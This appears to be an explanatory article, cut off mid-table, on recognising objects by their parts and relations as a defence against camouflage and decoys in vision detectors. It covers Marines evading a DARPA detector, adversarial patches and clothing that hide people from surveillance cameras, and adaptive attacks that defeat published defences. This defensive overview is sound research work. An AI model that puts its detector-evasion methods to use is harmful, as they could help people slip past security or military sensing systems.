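# Recognising objects by their parts and relations as a defence against camouflage and decoys

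## Why detectors that match appearance can be fooled

Object detectors are computer vision models that mark where objects are in an image and give each one a label, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score. They are used in security cameras, driverless cars and factory inspection lines. Most detectors identify objects by their overall appearance, so they can be fooled in two ways. Someone can disguise a real object so that the detector misses it, or put up a false one, such as a photograph, that the detector labels as the real thing. One proposed defence is to give the system knowledge of how objects are composed. For example, a person has a head, a torso and limbs connected in a fixed order, though clothes or furniture may cover some of them. A person is also warm and usually stands on something. A system with that knowledge might infer a person from two feet under a box, and might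 reject a cardboard figure because it is cold.

A trial by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, illustrates the weakness. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, recounts it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), with DARPA official Phil Root as his source. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a system to warn infantry squads of approaching people. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of the system to supply its training data. On the seventh day they played a game, which any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023). Two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two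 more crept up under a cardboard box, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked. The system detected none of the eight Marines, though the retellings describe the methods of only these five.

This story is second-hand, since Root told it to Scharre and the press repeated Scharre's account. It comes with no technical data, such as the type of model, the number of training images or the rate of false alarms. It also has no date, as both Business Insider and Futurism point out. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes field tests with Marines in California in early 2019, after experiments in 2018, and names Root as programme manager, but it does not mention the game. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that the story seemed to concern "an early prototype test", and that the next experiment exceeded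 expectations in a far more challenging environment. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result was no guide to what AI could do in 2023. The trial shows one way that detectors can fail, but it cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

### What a detector learns from labelled images

Detectors learn by supervised training. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes the procedure in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: a training algorithm receives labelled examples and adjusts the model to minimise a loss function, which is a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. For a detector, each label consists of a box around an object and the name of its class. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, give the usual loss as a weighted sum of three errors:

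$$L = w_1 L_{\text{class}} + w_2 L_{\text{object}} + w_3 L_{\text{box}}$$

The first term penalises a wrong class, the second a wrong judgement about whether the box contains an object, and the third a badly placed box. The class term is typically the negative logarithm of the model's score for the correct class. If the model gives "person" a score of 0.9 for a real person, the penalty is about 0.1; if it gives 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties.

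The training loss has no term for heads, torsos or legs. A model that boxes and labels every person in the training images correctly gets a low loss, whatever feature of the images it used to do so. If all those people were upright and walking, the rule "tall, narrow thing with a swinging lower half" works as well as knowledge of anatomy and is probably easier to learn. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) gives the standard account of shortcut learning, in which the model uses a rule that predicts well on the training data but becomes unstable when the data change. Scharre calls this change distributional shift. The detection of people is especially vulnerable to it because, as Root told Scharre, a tank looks like a tank even when it moves, whereas a walking human looks different from a standing one.

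Researchers disagree about which shortcuts image models take. Influential studies tested networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and concluded that many rely on texture. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) still reports a severe texture bias in standard convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition for years. It measures a bias of 55.11% in one common model, ResNet-50, and reduces it to 29.73% with a training penalty on local texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the older finding. But camouflage could still fool a network that relies on global shape. Such a network would do better on a man in odd clothing, but a man crouching under a box no longer has a man's outline, and a network can't infer from outline alone that feet imply legs.

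### Occlusion, camouflage, unfamiliar poses and decoys

The Marines' tricks caused several different kinds of failure. The cardboard box is a case of occlusion, in which something hides part of an object. Whatever remained visible of the two men was too little for a model designed to recognise whole walking figures. A remedy has to use the remaining evidence, such as a pair of shoes or the fact that boxes do not normally move.

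The fir tree disguise is mainly camouflage, meaning any change of appearance meant to keep a real object from being detected or correctly labelled. The branches hide the body, as occlusion does, but they also add evidence for a wrong label. Inference from visible parts helps less when most of those parts belong to a tree, so the defender needs a cue that the disguise doesn't change, such as body heat or a walking gait.

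Every limb of the somersaulting Marines was in view at one moment or another, but in a pose that the training data did not contain. Some experiments have studied this problem with still images of objects. Ollikka and Abbas (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that people do very well at it, while most of the networks and vision-language models they tested were brittle, with the exception of Gemini 1.5. When they shortened the viewing time, human performance fell to the level of the networks, which suggests that people do some extra processing to recognise an object in an odd pose. Those models are now several generations old, and scale may matter a good deal. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) had already found very large networks quite robust to unusual poses, among them SWAG,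 a model trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images. Yet SWAG is also on Ollikka and Abbas's list of brittle models, so the size of the gap between people and networks depends on the test. The 2022 paper also expressed doubt that anyone could collect enough pictures of objects in strange positions to solve the problem through training. Describing an object by its parts is another approach, because a head joins a neck whichever way up the person is.

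Nobody in the trial used a decoy, a false object meant to be detected as a real one. Decoys are fairly common elsewhere. NIST reports that ID.me, a face recognition service used by US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, some of which used images or videos of other people. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book, Scharre (2023) expects AI to place "a premium on camouflage, deception, and decoys" on the battlefield, because forces will find it harder simply to hide.

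Occlusion, camouflage and unfamiliar poses all produce misses, that is, real objects left undetected. Decoys produce false alarms, detections where there is no such object. Nguyen and colleagues draw the same line between attacks that aim at "object vanishing" and attacks that aim at "object fabrication", and they add a third aim, miscategorisation, in which the detector finds the object but names it wrongly. Their two error rates have different denominators:

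$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{missed objects}}{\text{all real objects}}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{false detections}}{\text{all negative cases}}$$

A detector reports an object only when its confidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Suppose a man under a box scores 0.2 and a life-size photograph of a man scores 0.95. Any threshold low enough to detect the man also admits the photograph. To fix both errors, the system must accept people on less visible evidence than before while demanding evidence that a photograph cannot supply. A defence that reduces one error can easily increase the other, and a test that counts only misses will not reveal an increase in false alarms. The game in the Marines story was such a test, so a useless system that raised an alarm at every passing box would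 have won it.

### Computed attacks, and how researchers test defences against them

The Marines improvised their deception, but most research concerns attackers who compute theirs. An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong, for instance a street photograph with faint added noise that makes a detector overlook a pedestrian. In the notation of Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$, searching for the $\delta$ that best serves the attack's aim while keeping the distance between $x$ and $x+\delta$ below a limit $\epsilon$. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) adds to the definition that the alteration changes the model's answer but not that of a person looking at the picture.

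The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change that a digital attack may make to any pixel. Digital images commonly store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, so researchers write the budget as a fraction of 255. With a budget of 8/255, an attack can change a pixel of brightness 120 to any value from 112 to 128, a difference that few people would notice.

This way of counting breaks down outside the computer. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, describe a physical attack as a passage from the virtual to the real and back: someone makes the pattern as an object, and a camera then photographs it under some particular light, angle and distance. They write the resulting image as

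$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + R(M(\delta), c)$$

where $M$ stands for the making, $R$ for the recapture by the camera and $c$ for the conditions. Both steps lose detail, and faint noise may not survive them. Physical attackers therefore mostly use an adversarial patch, a visible printed pattern designed to make a model miss or mislabel an object, and they give up on a small $\epsilon$. Wang and colleagues also note that the transfer is lopsided. Physical adversarial examples tend to work as digital ones, while digital examples often lose their force in the world. A defence that stops faint digital noise has thus shown nothing yet about a printed shirt, and neither result says much about a fir tree, which nobody optimised against any model.

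Much of the work on physical attacks targets person detectors. *PBCAT* (2025), a paper on training detectors to resist such attacks, describes their development from a first printed patch to repeating textures that work from several viewing angles, and then to textures that resemble ordinary camouflage cloth. Clothing with these camouflage-like textures can hide its wearer from leading detectors. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a survey by Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), extends this history to garments that work against visible-light and thermal cameras together, some of which the wearer can switch on at will. It also covers attacks that make a tracking system confuse one person with another. The survey lists five stages of testing: digital tests, laboratory tests with a printed or worn carrier, changes of distance and camera, persistence over many frames,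 and visible and thermal sensing combined. Most papers cover the early stages, and far fewer cover all five. The survey describes defences as still fragmented, since one that works against a particular garment or sensor often fails against the next.

Attackers also differ in what they know. NIST distinguishes three levels:

- A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, like an engineer who has a full copy of the detector and its training data.
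- A grey-box attacker knows part of it, for example which published design the camera uses but not the values its training produced.
- A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of the inside, like a stranger who can only hold things up to the camera and see whether the alarm sounds.

The Marines come closest to the grey-box case. Nothing suggests that they saw the model's internals, but it had been trained on data collected from them, so they could guess what that data lacked.

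An attacker without access to a detector can build a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attack also works on the detector. How well it transfers depends on the designs of the two models. According to *Corrupting Attention* (2026), researchers designed most attacks for convolutional detectors, and these transfer poorly to detectors built on transformers, a newer design that relates all regions of an image to one another. The paper then introduces an attack on that mechanism. A new type of detector may therefore seem robust for a while simply because few attacks have been designed for it.

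Two standard procedures make tests comparable. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a white-box attack that improves the perturbation in steps, bringing it back within the size limit after each one. AutoAttack runs a fixed set of four attacks and needs no tuning by the tester, so defenders are less likely to report results from a weak attack by accident. Researchers then report a model's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images it gets right, and its adversarial accuracy, the share of attacked images it gets right.

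The most studied defence is adversarial training, in which the developer trains a model on attacked images with their correct labels, for instance showing it the noise-altered pedestrian under the label "person". This improves accuracy on attacked images but tends to lower accuracy on clean ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 image classifiers hardened in this way with that of ordinarily trained models of the same or a closely related design. The 30 models for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, lost an average of 8.52 percentage points of clean accuracy. They averaged 73.12% on clean images and 46.69% under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, so they still got more than half of the attacked images wrong. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in a hundred classes, the mean loss of clean accuracy was 17.47 points at 8/255, although many of those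 comparisons rest on an approximate match of designs. The figures do not carry over directly to detectors, because classifiers name a whole image and do not have to find anything in it, but they give a baseline for judging other defences.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. If a camera system rejects any object that does not fit its surroundings, an adaptive attacker makes it mistake a pedestrian for something else that belongs on a pavement. Such attacks have defeated many published defences. NIST notes that Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen defences with attacks tailored to each. Real attackers may not need such sophisticated methods. In a study NIST cites of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, investigators found 100 adversarial examples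 among 4,600 uncertain cases. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring instead of optimisation.

### The claim that many parts are harder to change than one label

The case for composition as a defence is that changing many things at once should be harder than changing one. To fool an ordinary detector, an attacker has to change only the score for "person". The attacker has to change several things to fool a part-based model, which finds an object's parts first and uses them to decide what the object is. The same is true of a consistency check, which tests whether a detection agrees with its parts, its surroundings or another sensor. To make such a system classify a person as a tree, the attacker must alter the head, the torso, the limbs and the relations between them, so that the false parts still make up a believable whole.

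Recognising an object by its parts may make a system harder to fool, but how much harder depends on whether attacks on different parts succeed independently. Suppose that a system relies on five parts and that an attack on any one of them succeeds half the time. If the successes are independent, all five attacks succeed together in one case out of 32, or about 3%. But the five part detectors may well share most of their network and have learned from the same images, so a perturbation that fools one also fools the rest. In the worst case, the chance stays at one half and the extra parts add no protection. We can only find out where a given system lies between these extremes by measuring it.

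Early evidence is mixed. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the outputs of two models, one that boxes objects and one that outlines them pixel by pixel, and its check flagged every attacked image in its test sets. A perfect score is stronger evidence if the attacker knew about the check and tried to pass it. Nguyen and colleagues list two attacks that evade context checks by choosing false labels that normally occur together. NIST says that models combining several kinds of data, such as images and text, may gain some resilience, but that researchers have broken such models by attacking all the inputs at once.

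Checking more parts can make a system harder to hide from or harder to fool with a decoy, depending on how it combines them, but no rule gives the full benefit against both. If a system must detect all five parts before it reports a person, a decoy has to reproduce all five, but a person can hide by covering just one. If any single part is enough, a person has to hide all five, while a decoy needs only a convincing hand. A good photograph shows every part in its proper place, so no number of parts is enough to rule it out. The system also needs to check for a property that the picture lacks, such as warmth or depth.

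## Describing an object by its parts, their arrangement and its physical properties

A system that checks an object's parts needs a reference description that lists the parts, how they join, and physical properties such as warmth. The idea of describing objects by their parts comes from psychology and computer vision, and is older than the research on adversarial examples.

### Recognition by components

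In *Recognition-by-Components* (1987), the psychologist Irving Biederman proposed that people divide an object at its sharp inward folds, such as the crease where a handle meets a cup, and then match each piece to one of at most 36 simple volumes. He called these volumes geons, and they include blocks, cylinders, cones and wedges. Geons differ in basic properties of their edges, such as whether they are straight or curved, and parallel or not. A viewer can detect these properties from almost any angle and from a few points on each edge, so a geon should remain recognisable when the object turns or is partly covered.

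The arrangement of the geons matters as much as the list. An arc attached to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc attached to the top makes a pail, much as "fur" and "rough" contain the same sounds in a different order. Biederman counted the ways in which two geons can combine. One can be larger than the other, smaller or about equal (3 options). It can be above, below or beside the other, which he counted as 2.4 options because only about 80% of objects have a fixed top and bottom. The join can be central or off-centre (2), and it can lie on a long or a short surface of each geon (2 × 2). The number of possible two-geon objects is therefore

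$$36 \times 36 \times (3 \times 2.4 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2) \approx 74{,}649$$

A third geon raises the total to about 154 million. Biederman estimated that a person knows 30,000 objects, a figure he considered generous. If those objects are spread fairly evenly over the possible combinations, two or three geons in the right arrangement are enough to identify most of them. That would help both a system looking for a mostly hidden person and a forger making a decoy.

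Biederman tested the idea by showing 48 people line drawings of common objects for a tenth of a second each. When an object needed six or nine components to look complete and the drawing had only three or four, people still named it correctly almost 90% of the time. However, Biederman had kept the largest components and occasionally a smaller one that made the object easy to identify, such as an animal's eye. A real obstruction may hide those components and leave only less informative ones, such as an elbow and a shoe.

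In another experiment, closer to camouflage, he erased parts of the outlines in two ways. In one set of drawings, viewers could still recover each component by mentally continuing the remaining lines. People often failed to name these objects when they saw them for a tenth of a second, but named them accurately when they had longer. In the other set, he erased the lines at the inward folds, so that the outline of one component seemed to run on into the next. The median error rate for those drawings was 100%, and for most objects even five seconds of viewing did not help. A disguise that blurs the joints between components can therefore defeat recognition by parts, even when much of the outline remains visible.

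Colour and texture seem to matter less. People named simple line drawings about as well as full-colour photographs. They named the photographs 11 milliseconds faster, but with an error rate 3.9% higher. Biederman limited this result to objects with high-contrast edges and expected colour to help where edges are hard to find. Camouflage often makes edges hard to find, so the experiment does not rule out that camouflage colours impair recognition.

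These results support the use of parts in general, but Biederman acknowledged that none of them tested his particular set of geons, or even whether the set has a limit. A rival theory holds that people store views of an object and match new images to them. *Toward a unified model of face and object recognition*, a 2013 review, notes that a version of this theory based on features predicts imperfect recognition from new angles, as experiments with faces and unfamiliar objects have found. Such experiments do not settle the question, however. *Orientation Sensitivity at Different Stages of Object Processing* cites the psychologist Hummel's objection that performance can depend on viewpoint whether the brain stores views or parts. In David Marr's theory, for example, the brain builds a description centred on the object, but *Interpreting the orientation of objects* notes that the brain must first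 go through stages that depend on the viewer's position. A parts description can still be useful in a detector even if the brain works differently.

### Whether networks learn the arrangement for themselves

Evidence suggests that convolutional networks do not pick up the arrangement of parts while learning to classify objects, so a designer may still need to describe it. *MindSet* (2024), a set of tests that compare networks with human vision, includes one based on an older experiment in which people learned a few artificial shapes and then saw altered versions. Some alterations moved a part but kept its relation to the others, like sliding a shelf a little higher up a post. Others changed the relation, like moving the shelf from the side of the post to the top. People were much more likely to mistake an altered shape for the original when the relations stayed the same, but two standard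 convolutional networks treated both kinds of change alike.

In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning*, Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues asked whether people might acquire this sensitivity simply by learning to classify objects, but did not find it in networks trained on large sets of objects. People also see an object broken at a natural joint as more like the whole than the same object broken elsewhere. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* looked for this effect in VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, and found it in the middle layers but the reverse in the later ones, nearer the output. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* had concluded in 2018 that such networks encode short stretches of edge but not how these fit together.

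All of this work is on convolutional networks, so its findings may not hold for newer designs. Still, it means that training a system on class labels does not guarantee that it will learn to use the arrangement of parts.

### Scoring an arrangement of parts

Pictorial structures, introduced in computer vision in 1973, describe an object as a set of rigid pieces joined by springs. To find the object in an image, a program looks for positions where each piece matches the image beneath it and the springs do not have to stretch far. The penalty grows as the springs stretch, so a face with eyes set slightly wider apart than usual receives a small penalty, while one with an eye on the chin receives a large one.

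In 2010 Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, turned this scheme into one of the best detectors of its day, the deformable part model. It has a coarse template for the whole object, called the root, and smaller templates for the parts at twice the resolution. The templates record the direction and strength of edges. Every part has an anchor, which is its ideal position relative to the root, and a spring that ties it to the root but not to the other parts. The score of a candidate object is

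$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=0}^{n} m_i \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \cdot (dx_i,\, dy_i,\, dx_i^2,\, dy_i^2) \;+\; b$$

Here $m_i$ measures how well template $i$ matches the image, and template 0 is the root. $dx_i$ and $dy_i$ are how far part $i$ lies from its anchor, $d_i$ is a set of four weights that set the stiffness of its spring, and $b$ is a constant. With weights of (0, 0, 1, 1), the penalty is the squared distance from the anchor.

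Take a person model with two parts, a head and a pair of legs, weights of (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1) and a constant of −3.0. Suppose that the root matches with 2.0, the head with 1.5 and the legs with 1.2. The legs sit exactly on their anchor, and the head is one cell to the right of its anchor and two cells above it. The head's penalty is 0.1 × 1² + 0.1 × 2² = 0.5, and the score is

$$2.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 - 0.5 - 3.0 = 1.2$$

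If the head is instead three cells across and four cells down from its anchor, the penalty rises to 0.1 × 3² + 0.1 × 4² = 2.5, and the score falls to −0.8. But the program always picks the best position for each part. If the image patch at the anchor matches the head template with a score of only 0.2, the program places the head there without penalty, and the total is 2.0 + 0.2 + 1.2 − 3.0 = 0.4. With a threshold of 0, the program still reports a person.

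In the example, a missing or misplaced part lowers the score but does not by itself prevent detection, because good matches on other parts make up for it. This helps the detector recognise a person whose head is out of view, but it does not help it reject a photograph of a person.

The parts in these models may also not be ones a person would name. The training images had a box around each object but no labels for parts, so the program chose the parts itself. It placed six of them over the areas where the root template had the strongest edges, then alternated between finding the best position for each part in every training image and adjusting the templates and springs. Felzenszwalb and colleagues considered this an advantage because labelling parts by hand takes a long time and poorly chosen parts can make the model worse. In the 2008 round of PASCAL, a standard detection contest, their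 system scored highest in 9 of 20 categories and second highest in 8, and it was well ahead of the runner-up on people.

The program did badly on cats. Its 20 most confident false alarms for cats were all boxes around real cats' faces, which counted as errors because they left out the rest of the cat. Many of the training photographs showed only the face, so the program had learned to treat the face as the whole cat. A system that represented the face as one part of a cat could have used it as a cue to search for the body.

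### A description of a person

The templates a program chooses for itself may not correspond to anything with a name, so a defence based on parts such as heads and arms needs a description in those terms. The table describes a person in a way that a security camera might use. An entry is necessary if it holds for every living person, usual if it holds for most people most of the time, and possible if it is less common but consistent with a person being present.

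| | Necessary | Usual | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | A head and a torso | Two arms and two legs | A missing or artificial limb |
| Connections | The head joins the torso at the neck; any arm joins it at a shoulder, any leg at a hip | Head above torso, legs below | Upside down or curled up |
| Covering | None | Clothes over most of the skin, with the face and hands bare | A mask, a blanket, branches or a box over everything |
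| Temperature | A warm body | Bare skin warmer than its surroundings | An outer surface as cool as the air, as with a thick coat |
| Support | None | The ground, a seat or a vehicle bears the weight | In mid-jump, or hanging from a bar |

The necessary entries in the second row are linkage rules, which state that two parts of an object touch. They hold for a somersaulting Marine as well as for a walking one, whereas "head above torso" fails halfway through each roll. Linkage rules describe the body rather than its image, where the head may overlap the knee when someone bends to tie a shoelace, or a scarf can hide the neck. A check on a linkage rule therefore needs three possible results: the image confirms the rule, contradicts it or leaves it open. Only a contradiction counts against the detection. A shirt on a clothes hanger contradicts the first row of the table because the image shows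 nothing above the collar, but a man behind a hedge with only his legs showing does not contradict any rule.

Entries that are only usually true need more care. Suppose 1,000 people walk past a camera and both arms are visible on 700 of them. The rest have an arm behind their back or under a coat, or have only one. A system that rejected every figure without two visible arms would miss 300 people, and anyone could hide from it by putting an arm behind their back. Seeing two arms joined at the shoulders can reasonably raise the system's confidence that it has found a person, but not seeing them should lower it only a little. Biederman similarly argued that any theory of human vision must explain why we still recognise a chair that is missing a leg.

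The deformable part model's weighted sum suits entries that usually hold for an object, because each one can raise or lower the score without determining it alone. When an entry must hold, a contradiction can justify rejecting the candidate outright, provided that the sensor is good enough to establish the contradiction.

The table includes the last rows because decoys can match the others. A dressed shop mannequin has the right parts in the right order, wears clothes and stands on the floor. It differs from a person in temperature, although that difference is hard to measure through a coat or on a hot day.

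### Choosing parts for a thousand kinds of object

One person can write a description of people in an afternoon. A general recognition system needs descriptions of many other kinds of object, and for most of them the choice of parts is less obvious. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for choosing parts for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, as a basis for training classifiers that resist attack.

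They began with Wikidata, a public database of facts, which gives a hammer a handle, a striker and a hammerhead. Where Wikidata had no clear list, they asked volunteers which parts mattered for recognising the object. For most four-legged animals the volunteers considered a head, body, feet and tail sufficient, but for a ram they added horns. Further rules kept the lists consistent:

- The parts together must make up the whole object.
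- A category should have roughly three to eight parts. A maraca has only a head and a stick, so the stick became a joint and a handle.
- If two parts mostly coincide, only the larger one counts. An acoustic guitar has a fingerboard but no separate strings.
- If one part belongs to another, as horns belong to a head, the annotators record that relation. The dataset has 317 such relations in 201 categories.

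Annotators then outlined the parts by hand in 100 randomly chosen images for each of 910 categories. The other 90 categories came from an earlier dataset, PartImageNet. One person outlined all the images in a category, and inspectors checked ten of them. If two of the ten broke the rules, the inspectors sent the whole category back. The work took 50 annotators about 8,000 hours and produced 406,364 outlined areas, called part masks, covering about 3,300 kinds of part.

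That is an average of about four masks per image. But according to a table in the paper's appendix, 46% of the images have only one or two masks and almost none have more than six, which would put the average below 3.3. The table may count kinds of part, so that four feet count as one. Either way, many of the photographs show only a few parts, so a system trained on them must handle incomplete objects from the start.

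How a car is divided into parts depends heavily on the annotators' choices. PartImageNet had divided a car into body, side mirrors and tyres. Li and colleagues found this inadequate and asked for windows, wheels and the front, back, left, right and top sides. Every car has all of these parts, but no single photograph from the street can show them all, so a system that required the complete list would reject every car. The annotations record where the parts are and which part includes which, but unlike the person description, they have no linkage rules, temperatures or supports. Someone would have to add these by hand or infer them from the outlines.

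Some objects have no clear parts. The procedure failed on a flatworm, so Li and colleagues treated the whole animal as a single part. Biederman had excluded water, sand and snow from his theory because they have no fixed boundaries, and he supposed that people identify them by colour and texture. He also thought that a hairbrush or a keyboard needs a description of its texture as well as its parts, since nobody identifies each bristle or key first. A defence based on parts is poorly suited to an object with only one, because there is no internal arrangement to check. The system has to fall back on matching the object's appearance or checking its surroundings.

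Software that could outline any named part on request would save most of this labour. Li and colleagues tried two models from 2023. VLPart, which takes the names of parts as text, gave roughly sensible results for the kinds of part in its training data but failed on parts of unfamiliar objects. Segment Anything (SAM), a general outlining model, followed visible edges well but did poorly where they were faint, as between the parts of a camel, and it does not name what it outlines. The comparison is a poor guide to what current software can do because the models are old and it gives only example pictures, without scores.

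### Identifying vehicles from their equipment

A list of parts can describe an object that the system has never seen, as long as it has seen the parts elsewhere. Military vehicles suit this approach because they have distinct external parts. Most of these parts are rigid, which avoids the difficulty that Root described with walking and standing people. A system that can already find tracks, turrets and guns could in principle recognise a new type of tank from a written description of its equipment.

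Henkel, Keilbach and colleagues (2024), in *Part-aided military vehicle detection*, built a model on this principle. It detects a vehicle's parts and uses them to classify the vehicle, including types it was not trained on. They argue that this suits current conflicts, in which crews often modify their vehicles, and that it lets an operator check a classification against the visible parts. They report significant improvements over a baseline model, particularly where training images were scarce, and attribute them to less overfitting (memorising a small training set). The abstract gives no figures for the improvement or for accuracy on new types of vehicle.

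The abstract presents camouflage as one of the difficulties the model is meant to overcome, but mentions no test with decoys. An inflatable tank with a well-made turret, gun and tracks would match the parts list for a real tank but lack the heat of a running engine.

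## Recognising an object that is partly hidden

A camera often captures only some of a person's parts, and the system must decide how strongly the missing parts suggest that no person is there. If a box stands where the head should be, it explains why the head isn't visible, so the missing head is no longer evidence against a person being there. Statisticians call this explaining away.

### How an occluder changes the odds

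The effect is easiest to calculate with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false. Each observation multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{observation if a person is there})}{P(\text{observation if nobody is there})}$$

Suppose that one in a hundred large boxes on a street has a person under it, so the odds start at 1 to 99. A camera sees feet at the bottom of one box, which multiplies the odds by 20, and a hand at its side, which multiplies them by 30. The head and torso are out of sight. The box would block the view whether or not anyone was inside, so each of these missing parts has a likelihood ratio of 1. The odds become

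$$\frac{1}{99} \times 20 \times 30 \times 1 \times 1 = \frac{600}{99} \approx 6.1$$

which is a probability of about 86%.

A system with no model of occlusion reaches a different answer from the same image. Suppose its head detector misses 9% of heads in plain view and correctly reports no head in 90% of the places without one. Failing to detect a head then multiplies the odds by 0.09/0.90 = 0.1. If the system treats the torso in the same way, the odds fall to 6 to 99, a probability of about 6%.

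The ratio of 1 is correct only if something really covers the missing parts. For example, a pair of shoes might sit on a doormat below a glove on a railing, with a bare wall behind them. The detector may find them as much like feet and a hand as the real ones. A system that requires a visible occluder puts the probability of a person at 6%, because a person's head and torso would be in plain view. A system that can assume an occluder wherever a part is missing puts it at 86% again.

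Real boxes cause a further problem because, if a box could be hiding every missing part, hardly anything in the image can be evidence that no one is there. The table shows the result for 10,000 boxes, of which 100 hide someone. It assumes that feet are visible at 60% of the occupied boxes and something resembling feet at 3% of the empty ones. For hands the figures are 30% and 1%, so the ratios are 20 for feet and 30 for hands, as before.

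| The system reports a person if it sees | People found, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 9,900 empty boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Feet and a hand | 18 | 3 |
| Feet or a hand | 72 | 393 |
| A box | 100 | 9,900 |

When the first rule reports a person, it is right 86% of the time, but it misses most of the people. Finding all of them means reporting a person behind every box.

One way to limit false alarms is to make the system find the occluder as well as the visible parts. In *Object Detection with Grammar Models* (2011), Girshick, Felzenszwalb and McAllester built this requirement into a successor to the deformable part model. Their person detector has six main parts and six permitted patterns of visibility, from head and shoulders only to the whole body. If it leaves out any part, it must place an occluder, which has its own template learned from things that commonly hide people, such as tables.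 On the 2010 PASCAL data, the detector had an average precision of 47.5, compared with 44.4 for the earlier system. (Average precision is a score out of 100 that combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct.) The new design also had more flexible parts, so the occluder accounts for only some of the gain. All six patterns include the head and shoulders, so the model has no pattern for a person hidden by a box except for the feet.

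People also seem to use information from the occluder. Johnson and Olshausen (2005), in *The recognition of partially visible natural objects*, gave 40 volunteers the name of an object, then briefly showed them a photograph and asked whether it matched. Between 15% and 75% of the object was missing. In some images, coloured ovals lay in front of the object and hid parts of it. In others, the object had the same kind of holes but lay in front of the ovals, so the holes had no visible cause. The volunteers recognised objects better when the ovals hid the missing parts, even when they saw the image for only 40 milliseconds. Earlier experiments with simple letters and shapes had given conflicting results, but this study used photographs of natural objects, which are closer to what a security camera records.

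### How compositional networks work

Compositional convolutional networks allow an occluder to cover any part of an object. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced them, and Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) published a longer account under the same main title. The design keeps the early layers of an ordinary convolutional network, which turn an image into a coarse grid of features. It replaces the final layers, which would normally choose the label, with a model of parts and occluders. The training and use of the network involve four steps:

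1. **Finding part-like features.** Each position on the grid has a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes one patch of the image. The program groups similar vectors from all the training images and treats the centre of each group as a part. Nobody labels these parts, but many match something recognisable, such as the top of a bicycle wheel or the side of a school bus.
2. **Learning where the parts occur.** For each class, the program learns four spatial models, which roughly correspond to different viewpoints. Each model records how strongly to expect every part at every position, for example where the tyres are on a car seen from the side.
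3. **Learning what occluders look like.** The program learns five occluder models from natural images that contain none of the target objects. Some fit plain surfaces best and others fit textured ones. They have no spatial layout, because an occluder can be anywhere.
4. **Choosing an explanation for each position.** The network compares how well the object model and the occluder models fit the features at each position, and uses whichever fits better. It combines the results over the whole grid and chooses the class and viewpoint with the highest total.

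For class $y$ and viewpoint $m$, the likelihood of the feature grid $F$ is

$$p(F \mid y, m) = \prod_i \Big[(1-\pi)\sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, v_k(f_i)\Big]^{1-z_i} \Big[\pi \sum_k \beta_k\, v_k(f_i)\Big]^{z_i}$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature vector at position $i$, and $v_k(f_i)$ measures how closely it resembles part $k$. The weight $\alpha_{i,k}$ is how strongly this class and viewpoint lead the network to expect part $k$ at that position, while $\beta_k$ is how strongly the best-fitting occluder model leads it to expect part $k$ anywhere. The switch $z_i$ is 1 if an occluder covers the position and 0 if the object is visible there. The designer fixes $\pi$, the probability of occlusion at any position, in advance. The resemblance has the form

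$$v_k(f_i) = \frac{e^{\sigma \mu_k \cdot f_i}}{Z(\sigma)}$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of group $k$, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the value falls as the two vectors diverge, and $Z$ scales the result so that it is a probability density.

For example, suppose a bush hides half of a car and the grid has only four positions. The first two show a wheel and a window, and the last two show leaves. If occlusion and visibility are equally likely in advance, $\pi$ has no effect on the comparison, and the models might fit as follows.

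| | Wheel | Window | Leaves | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car model | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
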